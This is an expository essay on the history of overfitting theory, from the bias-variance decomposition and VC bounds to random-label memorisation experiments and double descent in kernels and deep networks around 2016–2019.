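# Overparameterised Deep Learning around 2019: Paradigm Change or Rediscovery?

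## Overfitting and the textbook rule against exact fits

A model overfits when it matches the examples it learned from so closely that it copies their accidents and therefore predicts badly on new cases. For decades textbooks advised readers, as a rule of thumb, to distrust a model that fits its examples perfectly. Between 2016 and 2019 several research groups showed that large neural networks (models made of many simple connected units with adjustable weights), and some much simpler models, can fit their examples perfectly and still predict well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, presented one such result as a "previously unknown pattern", though they added that others had already seen part of it in neural networks. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, a forum post of the same year, credits them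 with discovering the pattern first. Critics answered that physicists and pattern-recognition researchers had published the same pattern long before, and that older theories already explained it. Whether this was a paradigm change or a rediscovery depends partly on which version of the old rule is meant, because there were several.

The main dates are these:

- 1989: Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, called it "well known" that models with too many parameters predict badly on new data. In the same year physicists published an error curve that peaks and then falls again.
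- 1998: Vladimir Vapnik's book *Statistical Learning Theory* gave the full account of how a model's richness limits what theory can promise about it. A rival guarantee, in which the size of a network's weights counts and their number does not, reached a journal in the same year.
- 2012: AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights trained on about 1.2 million photographs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and very large networks became normal.
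- 2016: Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit labels assigned at random.
- 2019: Belkin and colleagues coined "double descent" for test error that falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model grows.
- 2025: Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, argued that the textbook account of overfitting gives people harmful advice. Ben Recht was one of Zhang's co-authors in 2016, so he is a party to the dispute.

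### Training error, test error and two senses of overfitting

In this literature, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two, a slope and a height; a neural network's parameters are its weights, often millions of them. Training means searching for parameter values that give a small training error, which is the average error on a set of examples. Users of the model care about the test error, which is the same average taken over new examples from the same source.

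Training error is a poor guide to test error because anyone can reduce it to zero. *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, shows how to do this with any fitted model by storing the training data beside it and returning the stored answer whenever a stored input comes up again. This brings the training error to zero without improving predictions for new inputs.

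Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the noise. A straight line can pass through any two points with different inputs, and a polynomial of degree nine, which has ten coefficients, can pass through any ten. A model with more parameters than it needs for an exact fit is overparameterised, and the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible is the interpolation threshold. For a model with several outputs, such as one for each category of picture, Belkin and colleagues estimate the threshold by multiplying the number of examples by the number of outputs. By that method, an exact fit to ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in a thousand categories, might require a billion parameters, more than many of the networks trained on it had. A network can therefore have more weights than there are training pictures and still be below the threshold.

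Regularisation is anything that makes a learning method prefer simpler or smaller solutions. A programmer can add it deliberately, for example by penalising large weights, or it can be a by-product of the training procedure, for example when someone stops the training early.

The word "overfitting" has two senses. *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, defines it in its chapter *Generalization* as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution". In this sense, a model has overfitted if it has absorbed noise. In the other sense, it has overfitted only if the noise it absorbed makes it predict badly. For this second sense, *What is overfitting?*, an abstract from the philosophers at Stuttgart's high-performance computing centre, adds that the modeller decides how large a gap between training and test error counts as overfitting, and that the decision depends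 among other things on how noisy the data are. There was little need for two words while absorbing noise and predicting badly seemed always to go together, but newer results show that a model can absorb noise and still predict well. A network that reproduces every wrong label in its training set has by definition overfitted in the first sense, but whether it has overfitted in the second has to be measured. "Benign overfitting" is the later name for cases where the measured harm is small.

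### The bias-variance decomposition

The usual argument for the rule starts from a piece of algebra that Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought to the neural-network community. Suppose that an outcome $y$ equals some true function $f(x)$ plus random noise with average zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A learning method takes a training set $D$ and returns a prediction $h_D(x)$. With another training set from the same source it would have returned a somewhat different prediction. Write $\bar h(x)$ for the average prediction over all the training sets one might have drawn. Then the expected squared error on a new outcome at $x$ is

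$$\sigma^2 + \left(\bar h(x) - f(x)\right)^2 + E_D\left[\left(h_D(x) - \bar h(x)\right)^2\right].$$

The noise term $\sigma^2$ is the same for every method. The middle term is the square of the bias, which is how far the method's predictions are off on average. A straight line, for example, is biased when the true relationship is curved. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction varies from one training set to the next.

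A small calculation shows where the U-shaped curve comes from. We take ten equally spaced points from one end of a full sine wave of height 1 to the other, and add noise with standard deviation 0.3 (variance 0.09) to each. We then fit polynomials of increasing degree by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. Each fitted coefficient adds a tenth of the noise variance, so the variance of the fit, averaged over the ten inputs, is 0.009 times the number of coefficients. The squared bias depends on how well a polynomial of that degree can follow a sine wave. Test error here means the average squared error on fresh noisy measurements at the same ten inputs.

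| Degree | Coefficients | Squared bias | Variance | Expected training error | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.265 | 0.018 | 0.337 | 0.373 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.180 |

Training error falls to zero. Test error falls steeply while extra coefficients remove bias, reaches its minimum at the cubic, and then rises because further coefficients have no bias left to remove and only fit noise. At degree nine the curve passes through every training point, and its test error is exactly twice the noise. The rise looks gentle because the table covers only the ten training inputs. Between those inputs, especially near the two ends, the degree-nine polynomial swings much more widely and its error is much larger.

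Teachers still use examples of this kind. In *Generalization* (Gardos, 2026), a set of slides for a Boston University data-science course, a cubic also has the lowest test error, and the ninth-degree curve illustrates overfitting.

The table stops at ten coefficients, as most teaching in effect did. With eleven or more, infinitely many polynomials pass through all ten points, least squares no longer determines a single solution, and the formula behind the variance column breaks down. Geman and colleagues noted in passing that when the degree exceeds the number of points, the solution reached may depend critically on the algorithm and where it starts. They took this as a further source of variance, but it could also have been a reason to ask which algorithms lead to good solutions.

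### Why the decomposition does not force a trade-off

The decomposition is always true for squared error. Writing the error $h_D - f$ as $(h_D - \bar h) + (\bar h - f)$ and squaring it gives two squared terms and a cross term. Averaged over training sets, the cross term is $2(\bar h - f)$ times the average of $h_D - \bar h$, and that average is zero by the definition of $\bar h$. The proof uses no facts about polynomials, networks or complexity, so the identity holds even for a method that ignores its data.

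The bias-variance decomposition therefore cannot show that lowering one term raises the other. In a Montreal master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff: Textbooks Need an Update*, Neal (2019) explains that bias and variance would have to move in opposite directions if the total error stayed constant, but nothing keeps it constant. Recht notes that no law of functional analysis makes one term large when the other is small, and that both can be zero. For example, fitting a straight line to noiseless data from a straight line makes both zero, while guessing wildly around a wrong answer makes both large. In the sine-wave example, doubling the number of measurements would halve the variance at every degree and leave the bias roughly unchanged.

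The bias-variance trade-off is a further claim about how bias and variance change along a particular scale of complexity. It holds as the degree of a polynomial increases up to the interpolation threshold, but it can fail as a neural network gets wider, with more units in each layer. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured bias and variance in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* and found that both can fall as the network's width increases.

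Geman and colleagues wrote that there is "often a tradeoff", and a few pages later, without the "often", that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Besides the algebra, they supported the stronger claim by arguing that a machine versatile enough to approximate many different functions must be sensitive to the quirks of the data it happens to see. This is plausible, and right for many methods, but versatility determines only which functions the machine can represent, not which one the training procedure will pick. A very versatile machine would have low variance if its training procedure settled on much the same smooth function whichever sample it was given.

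The idea is also older than the formula now used to express it. Neal traces it to the early 1950s, when the statistician Ulf Grenander wrote of an "uncertainty principle", and finds it in a 1990 textbook by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, two years before Geman. He also notes that the error measures used for classification, such as the share of wrong answers, have no such clean additive decomposition, yet textbooks still apply the trade-off to classifiers. This fits the reading that people already had the intuition and the algebra gave it authority.

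The "classical" view covers at least four claims: that test error is U-shaped in model size, that a model with zero training error will predict poorly, that theoretical guarantees require limited capacity, and that practitioners should use fewer parameters than they have data points. Critics and defenders tend to treat these as one doctrine, although they come from different people and are not equally well established.

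### The claim that test error is U-shaped in model size

For a few simple methods, half of this has been proved. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard graduate textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, shows that variance in linear regression with fixed inputs grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The proof requires a certain matrix to be invertible, which is impossible once there are more parameters than data points. The proof also covers only the variance. Whether total error follows a U-shaped curve depends on how fast the bias falls, and therefore on the true relationship, which is unknown.

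Elsewhere the U-shaped test-error curve is an empirical regularity, which holds reliably for many methods. Neal's examples include smoothing splines as the smoothing is relaxed, decision trees as they grow, and polynomials as their degree rises. He also lists a partial exception from 2003. In boosting, which adds up many weak predictors, variance grows more slowly with each round, so test error can level off instead of climbing as in the standard picture. The textbook authors hedged accordingly. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, variance "tends to increase" with complexity, and an introductory text by some of the same authors presents the pattern "as a general rule".

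The evidence from neural networks was thin from the start. Geman and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, networks with up to 15 hidden units (the units between input and output) learned from 100 examples to tell which side of a sine curve a point lay on. A single hidden unit did best when the classes overlapped, and 15 did best when they did not. In the second, networks learned handwritten digits from 200 examples at a time, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random to make the task harder. The researchers generally repeated the training on 50 different samples to estimate bias and variance. Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, which predict by averaging over nearby examples, gave clean trade-off curves on the digits, but the networks did not. "The basic trend is what we expect", they wrote, but they attributed a dip in variance among the largest networks to convergence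 problems and their decision to stop training early.

Neal reads the same plot as showing that variance falls over roughly its last two thirds, and concludes that there was never strong evidence for a trade-off in network size. The network's dimensions give this some support. With 256 input pixels and ten outputs, each hidden unit adds 267 weights, so the largest network, with 24 hidden units, had about 6,400 weights for 200 examples. Belkin puts the threshold where the number of weights equals the number of examples times the number of outputs, which here would be between seven and eight hidden units. Most of the plot lies beyond that point, which is also about where Neal sees the variance start to fall. The coincidence is weak evidence, because Geman and colleagues stopped training each network when it performed best and never trained it to an exact fit. But the best-known demonstration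 of the trade-off in neural networks was mostly an experiment on overparameterised ones, and Geman and colleagues explained away the results that did not match the trade-off.

### The claim that zero training error means poor prediction

Critics most often quote a sentence from page 221 of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, where Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wrote that a model with zero training error "is overfit to the training data and ...". Belkin and colleagues call this view the textbook corollary of the U-shaped curve and say it is "still widely accepted".

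The rule appears in a chapter on estimating test error, as a warning not to trust training error, and it is sound for that purpose. As a general statement, it joins the two senses of overfitting with an "and". The first half is true by definition if the data are noisy. The second half is an empirical generalisation, as the word "typically" indicates.

Morgan and Bourlard put the point more strongly, using the example of a time-series model with as many parameters as data points, which reproduces its data without error and would "generally be of no value". The Munich slides in *Introduction to Machine Learning* make the weaker claim that exact interpolators are "not necessarily good", because they fit the noise too. Nothing that happened after 2016 contradicts this weaker claim. The version on page 221 holds only if "typically" refers to the models in use at the time. Even then there were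 awkward cases, such as the simplest nearest-neighbour rule, which has zero training error by construction.

### The claim that guarantees require limited capacity

Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved theorems about when a low training error justifies any confidence about test error. The theorems use a measure of how rich a class of models is. For classifiers this measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Three points in the plane can be labelled plus or minus in eight ways, and if the points are not in a row, some straight line separates the pluses from the minuses for each labelling. No arrangement of four points allows all sixteen labellings, so the VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is 3. For flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions it is $d+1$.

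The main result, as set out by Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a conference paper of 1991, concerns a class with VC dimension $h$ and $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

$$\text{test error} < \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right)-\ln\eta}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\eta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.25 when $h$ is 100 and about 0.63 when $h$ is 1,000. When $h$ is 10,000 it is 1.3, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Vapnik claimed only that when examples are few relative to $h$, even zero training error "does not guarantee a small probability of error".

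As Neal points out, these are upper bounds, so they do not show that a high-capacity model will do badly. Showing that would require a lower bound that applies to the cases met in practice. The theory is deliberately worst-case. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, explains that any analysis of when minimising training error works must consider the worst function in the class, and the bounds above hold for every possible source of data. Geman and colleagues had already complained in 1992 that the sample sizes derived from such arguments were "prohibitively large", though they allowed that there might be room for improvement.

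Vapnik used the bound to derive a procedure called structural risk minimisation. It arranges the models in nested classes of increasing VC dimension, finds the best fit within each class, and chooses the class for which training error plus the square-root term is smallest. As $h$ grows, the training error falls and the square-root term rises, so their sum is U-shaped. This sum is only an upper bound on the test error, which may have a different shape.

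Unlike the textbook rule against exact fits, this theory has no penalty for zero training error as such. Vapnik's refined version of the bound becomes tighter when training error is zero, so the best guarantee is for a model from a small class that fits its data perfectly. Capacity also doesn't have to mean the number of parameters. Vapnik's ways to build the nested classes included adding hidden units, but also keeping one network and limiting the total size of its weights, as weight decay does. He reported that on handwritten zip codes a special form of weight decay cut the error of a five-layer network from 5.1% to 4.1% with the architecture unchanged. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991) wrote in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* that capacity also depends on the properties of the input and the learning algorithm itself.

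The clearest case is the margin, the distance between a boundary and the nearest examples. If the data lie within a sphere of radius $R$ and the boundary must keep a margin of at least $\Delta$, the VC dimension is at most $\min(R^2/\Delta^2,\, d) + 1$. With a radius of 1, a margin of 0.1 and a million input dimensions, this bound is 101, even though the classifier has more than a million weights. Vapnik built a practical method, the support vector machine, on this theorem, so it is a mistake to cite him for the view that models must have few parameters.

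The theorem became a rule of thumb mostly through teaching. Neal quotes a 2012 textbook by Yaser Abu-Mostafa and colleagues, who concede that the VC bound is loose but argue that it tends to be "equally loose for different learning models", so it can still be used to compare them. They offered this as an observation about real applications, and the theorem does not imply it. If this holds, models with lower VC dimension will usually predict better. The newer experiments cast doubt on the observation for neural networks, whose VC dimension grows with the number of weights.

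### The advice to use fewer parameters than data points

The advice to use more training examples than weights came more often from engineers than from theorists. In 1987 Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of neural networks, recommended ten training examples for every weight, a guideline known as "Uncle Bernie's Rule". Morgan and Bourlard tested guidelines of this sort, and their findings were milder than Widrow's rule.

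In their first experiment, networks with 4 to 128 hidden units sorted 64 noisy points into 16 classes. Small networks did best on the noisier data. On the cleaner data, a network with five times as many weights as there were numbers in the training inputs had the highest test score, 40.8% correct, and one with ten times as many scored within a fraction of a point of it. With longer training, the largest network's test score dropped to 28.1% while its training score rose to 91.1%. The second experiment used about 27,000 training examples from recordings of German speech, and stopped training when the test score no longer improved.

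| Hidden units | Parameters per training example | Correct on test data (%) | Correct on training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 54.2 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| 50 | 2.31 | 60.6 | 73.7 |
| 200 | 9.3 | 59.6 | 86.7 |

The peak falls just below one parameter per example, consistent with the advice. But performance dropped by only 3.1 percentage points with ten times as many parameters, and the network with 9.3 parameters per example still comfortably beat the smallest one. Morgan and Bourlard acknowledged that earlier guidelines "may have been conservative", and thought their most important result was that monitoring performance on separate data during training made the choice of size matter much less. They still concluded that networks with many more parameters than measurements "will certainly reach lower levels of peak performance" than simpler ones, but their own cleaner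 data contradict this. None of their networks reached zero training error, so the experiments don't show what happens once the fit is exact.

Recht rejects the whole tradition. "Don't tell people that you need fewer parameters than data points", he writes. In another post he lists the lessons of his first machine-learning class, including that interpolating models won't generalise and that one has to regularise, and calls them all terrible advice. He recommends collecting as much data as possible, setting some of it aside as a test set, finding as many models as one can that fit the rest exactly, and keeping the one with the lowest test error. The test set protects against choosing a bad model, but it does not explain why any of the exact fits should be good. Recht concedes this, saying that a lot of "magic" still happens in the search for them.

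## The experiments that challenged the rule, 2016 to 2019

### Image networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio, Recht and two colleagues tested how much a standard image network can memorise. They trained networks on pictures with their true labels, and then on the same pictures with random labels. Random labels have no connection with the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising each picture's label.

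Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Two of the networks were small versions of well-known designs, Inception and AlexNet, and the other two were plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each had between 24 and 35 weights per training picture. The researchers used stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each based on only a few examples. They switched two regularisers on and off: weight decay and, for Inception and AlexNet, random cropping, which gives the network slightly different versions of the same picture.

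| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, regularisers on (%) | Test accuracy, regularisers off (%) | Training accuracy on random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 |

With the regularisers off, all four networks fitted the true labels perfectly, and Inception still classified 85.75% of new pictures correctly. Inception also fitted the random labels perfectly with the same settings, though training took a small multiple of the usual time. Its accuracy on new pictures then fell to about 10%, which is chance.

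The researchers also tried corrupting only some of the labels. The network still fitted every training label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So the network could memorise wrong labels and still learn from the right ones.

On ImageNet, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels. When trained on true labels, its first guess was right for 77.8% of new pictures with all regularisers on and 59.8% with none. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good prediction. Whether it is necessary depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose, since 18 points is a large drop but 59.8% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels, which is an exception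 to the claim that regularisation is not sufficient.

Their main target was theory. Inception's design, size and training procedure were the same in the true-label and random-label runs, yet the gap between training and test error grew from 14 percentage points to 90. A quantity that ignores the labels has the same value in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. The VC dimension is such a quantity. Another is uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when someone replaces a single example. A third measure, Rademacher complexity, is almost a formal version of the experiment:

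$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is a label of $+1$ or $-1$ chosen by coin toss, and $h(x_i)$ is a model's prediction, between $-1$ and $1$. If every such labelling has a model in the class $\mathcal H$ that fits it, the complexity takes its maximum value of 1 and the bound on test error is useless. The bounds remain true, but they do not explain why these networks predict well.

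Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network does not have to be especially large to memorise its data. One hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights are enough to assign any numbers to any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. The construction orders the inputs along a line and gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just before it, so the output weights can be set one at a time from left to right. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to about 102,000 weights.

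They acknowledged that Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had already argued, from experiments in 2014, that something other than size must limit capacity. They presented the random-label test as their own contribution, and restated their conclusions in 2021. One of their side results already suggested that the problem extended beyond neural networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they fitted the training labels exactly with a kernel method, which amounts to solving one linear equation per training example. Its test error was 1.2%, and regularisation did not improve it.

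### Kernel machines fitted exactly to noisy labels

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, studied this simpler kind of model in detail. A kernel machine predicts from a new input's similarity to each of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x_i,x),\qquad K(x,z)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

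The Gaussian kernel $K$ is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. There are as many coefficients $\alpha_i$ as training examples, so an exact fit always exists unless the same input appears with two different labels. On six real datasets of images, speech and text, exact fits predicted as well, or nearly as well, as models stopped earlier in training.

Good results on real data are compatible with the textbook rule if the labels contain hardly any noise, so Belkin, Ma and Mandal added noise themselves. In one artificial dataset, two classes overlapped so much that even the best possible classifier errs in 15.9% of cases. Kernel machines that fitted every training label stayed within about five percentage points of the best possible error, even when the researchers randomised some of the labels. On MNIST, they randomised up to 80% of the labels. At 80%, the best possible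 error on equally noisy test labels is 72%, because a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance. Guessing gives an error of 90%. Kernel machines that fitted the noisy training labels exactly stayed close to the best possible error as the noise increased, and at 80% they still did much better than guessing. This is clearer evidence for benign overfitting than Zhang's, because it compares the error with the best that any method could achieve.

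It also rules out an easy repair of the theory. Theorists usually measure a kernel machine's capacity by its norm, roughly how sharply the function varies, rather than by counting coefficients. Belkin, Ma and Mandal proved that for $n$ examples with noisy labels in $d$ dimensions, the norm of any function that fits the labels with a fixed margin grows at least as fast as $Ae^{Bn^{1/d}}$, where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Most available bounds depend on a power of the norm, so they become useless as the data grow. The theorem has less force at realistic sizes, because in 50 dimensions $n^{1/d}$ rises only from 1.20 to 1.32 as $n$ goes from ten thousand to a million. The measurements are more persuasive. Randomising 1% of the labels in a clean artificial dataset raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about the best possible level.

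How easily a kernel fitted random labels had little to do with how well it predicted. The Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp point where the Gaussian is smooth, needed 4 passes through the MNIST data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random labels. The Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes and 873 passes respectively, but the two kernels predicted about equally well.

Belkin, Ma and Mandal acknowledged that others had seen boosting and random forests perform well while fitting the training data exactly, but they claimed that nobody had recognised how systematic the effect was in kernel methods. They concluded that the effect was unlikely to depend on the structure of deep networks.

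### The peak at the interpolation threshold

Neither study varied model size step by step, so neither tested the U-shaped curve. Belkin and colleagues did both in their double-descent paper, which they posted in December 2018 and published in July 2019.

Their cleanest experiment used random Fourier features. The model is a sum of $N$ waves,

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{i\langle v_k,x\rangle},$$

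with directions and frequencies $v_k$ drawn at random and then kept fixed. Only the coefficients $a_k$ have to be learned, so training is ordinary linear regression. When many solutions fit the data exactly, the researchers took the minimum-norm solution. They trained the model on 10,000 MNIST images and increased $N$. Test error first followed the familiar U, then climbed to a peak at exactly 10,000 features, where the classifier was no better than guessing. Beyond the peak it fell again, to below the bottom of the U. The best predictor of all was the kernel machine that the model approaches as $N$ goes to infinity. Subsets of four other datasets, including speech and newsgroup text, gave similar curves. The explanation that Belkin and colleagues offered is that a larger collection of waves contains smoother exact fits.

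A peak at $N = 10{,}000$ fits their rule that the threshold equals examples times outputs, because each of the ten digit classes has its own $N$ coefficients. In the second experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned all its weights from 4,000 MNIST images, so the rule puts the threshold at 40,000 parameters. Each hidden unit has 785 incoming weights (one per pixel and a constant) and ten outgoing ones, and there are ten further constants, so $H$ hidden units give $795H+10$ parameters. The threshold is therefore at about 50 hidden units, which is where the peak appeared.

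The evidence from this network is weaker than the evidence from random features. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, the longer preprint of the same article, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) explain that small networks often got stuck during training. Below the threshold, they therefore started each network from the weights of the next smaller one, reduced the step size over time, and stopped once classification error reached zero. Above it, they started from random weights and trained for a fixed 6,000 passes through the data. The procedure changed at the point where the curve was supposed to turn. As a check, they repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights throughout. The results were much noisier, but the researchers could still make out the double descent.

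The random-forest result depends even more on the choice of horizontal axis. A random forest averages many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues grew a single tree until it fitted 10,000 images exactly, then added more trees of that size. Test error fell, rose and fell again, but the second fall came from averaging, which reduces variance in any case. The result is good evidence that an average of exact fits can predict well, but weaker evidence for a single curve, because the horizontal axis counts leaves up to the threshold and trees beyond it.

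Belkin and colleagues wrote that the classical U-shaped curve is the better guide for the many ImageNet networks that have fewer than the billion or so parameters their rule requires to reach the threshold. But in Zhang's experiments, Inception V3, with roughly 24 million weights and no regularisers, fitted 99.5% of the true ImageNet labels. A likely reason is that the rule is based on the number of equations a network must satisfy to reproduce every output value exactly, as a squared-error fit requires. To classify a picture correctly, a network only has to give the right category the highest score. Whether an ImageNet network was past the threshold therefore depends on which training error is measured.

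### Three studies with overlapping results

Belkin and colleagues cited earlier observations of the transition in neural networks, three of them from about the preceding fourteen months. Advani and Saxe (2017) had already described the peak in October 2017, in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*. They analysed a linear "student" network that learns from examples produced by a noisy "teacher", and found that long training does most harm when the student has exactly as many parameters as examples. Making the network smaller or larger reduces the harm. Simulations with non-linear networks and with MNIST showed the same pattern. In their solution, the starting weights also matter when there are more parameters than examples, because training leaves the weights unchanged in some directions, and large starting values there continue to increase the error. They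 presented their account of how error develops during training as new, but noted that the error reached at the end had "long been known".

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), a group of physicists in Lausanne and Paris, found the peak in deeper networks. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, they trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones. Test error had a sharp cusp at the network size where training error first reached zero. They compared this point with jamming, the moment when grains in a container become too crowded to avoid touching. The threshold grew in proportion to the number of examples for random data, but was much lower and grew more slowly for real digits, so it was not simply one parameter per example. They called Advani and Saxe's study a "natural predecessor" of their own.

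In the same month, Neal and colleagues published the bias and variance measurements mentioned in the previous section. They trained 50 networks at each width on resampled versions of the data, in one case using only 100 MNIST digits with networks far larger than the data. They separated the variance due to random starting weights, which fell as networks grew wider, from the variance due to the choice of training examples, which rose slowly and then levelled off. Adding layers did not have the same effect as adding width, so their finding does not cover every way of enlarging a network. They described the work of Spigler and Belkin as independent and concurrent.

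### Wider networks, longer training and more data

By late 2019 the peak was well documented in simple models and small networks. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for it in the kinds of network that practitioners used. They varied the width of two image networks, the standard 18-layer ResNet18 and a plain five-layer convolutional network, and the size of Transformers, the design behind modern language models, on translation tasks. They trained far longer than usual, for example 4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets. They also added label noise to some of the image data by giving a fixed share of pictures a random wrong label.

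| Data | Network | Added label noise | Peak as size grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, stochastic gradient descent | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, stochastic gradient descent | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, Adam optimiser, no augmentation | none | yes | not reported |
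| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer, stochastic gradient descent | none | yes | no |
| Translation | Transformer | none | yes | no |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories. Adam is a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.

The last column concerns "epoch-wise" double descent, an epoch being one pass through the training data. With noisy labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all its data, and fell again with further training. With 10% noise, the final error could be lower than the first minimum. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, the error fell and then rose, so it was best to stop training early. The smallest networks kept improving. To the best of Nakkiran and colleagues' knowledge, epoch-wise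 double descent was new, but in their table it appeared only with added noise.

They also found cases where more data made predictions worse. A larger training set usually lowers the whole error curve, but it also moves the peak towards larger models, because a model must be larger to fit more examples. For some Transformers of intermediate size, this shift outweighed the general drop in error, and training on 18,000 sentences gave worse translations than training on 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), which appeared the same month, examines the same effect in linear regression.

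To bring the three effects together, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ on data from a source $D$ as

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T)=\max\left\{n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim D^n}\left[\text{training error of } T(S)\right]\le\varepsilon\right\}.$$

"Deep Double Descent" (2019) defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most $\varepsilon$, set to 0.1 in the experiments. Longer training or a wider network raises this number, while noisier labels lower it. The paper hypothesises that more complexity reduces test error when the number is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may raise or lower it when the two are close. Unlike the VC dimension, the measure depends on the labels and the training procedure, and changing either moved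 the peak in test error in the experiments.

The hypothesis is hard to refute, as its proposers partly admitted. They had no formal definition of "well below" or "well above", and no theory of how wide the critical zone should be. Researchers can also determine effective complexity only by training models and seeing what they fit. The hypothesis usefully describes where the peak lies but does not explain why it occurs.

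In *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) called the basic double descent effect "not a novel observation" and credited Belkin and still earlier work. Their contribution was to show how widely it occurs in modern networks and to extend it to training time and sample size.

### When the peak appears and when it vanishes

Label noise is the condition that matters most consistently. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, Nakkiran's ResNets showed only a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak as the researchers added wrong labels. They thought noise stood in for any mismatch between the model and the data and was not itself essential, which would explain the peaks on the harder CIFAR-100 and in translation. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports a peak for five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 even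 with no added noise, and suggests that mistakes in the dataset's own labels may cause it. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical study of a simplified kind of network, found double descent in simulations with noiseless data and a stronger version with noise. This supports the view that noise amplifies the peak but need not cause it, though the analysis could not determine exactly when the peak occurs.

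The peak during training also appears only if the network is large enough. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which used 20% wrong labels, only networks wide enough to fit the training data showed this peak.

Early stopping usually removes the peak. In Spigler's experiments the cusp disappeared when the researchers took each network at its best point in training, and Advani and Saxe found that error under optimal stopping fell as networks grew. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same in many cases, with the exception of ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise, which kept their peak. Other regularisation can also flatten the peak if it is strong enough. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Deep double descent*, describes the effect as appearing without early stopping or regularisation. This is slightly too simple, because the five-layer networks still showed a peak with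 weight decay and 20% label noise. According to the 2026 analysis of simplified networks, the strength of regularisation needed may depend on the amount of noise.

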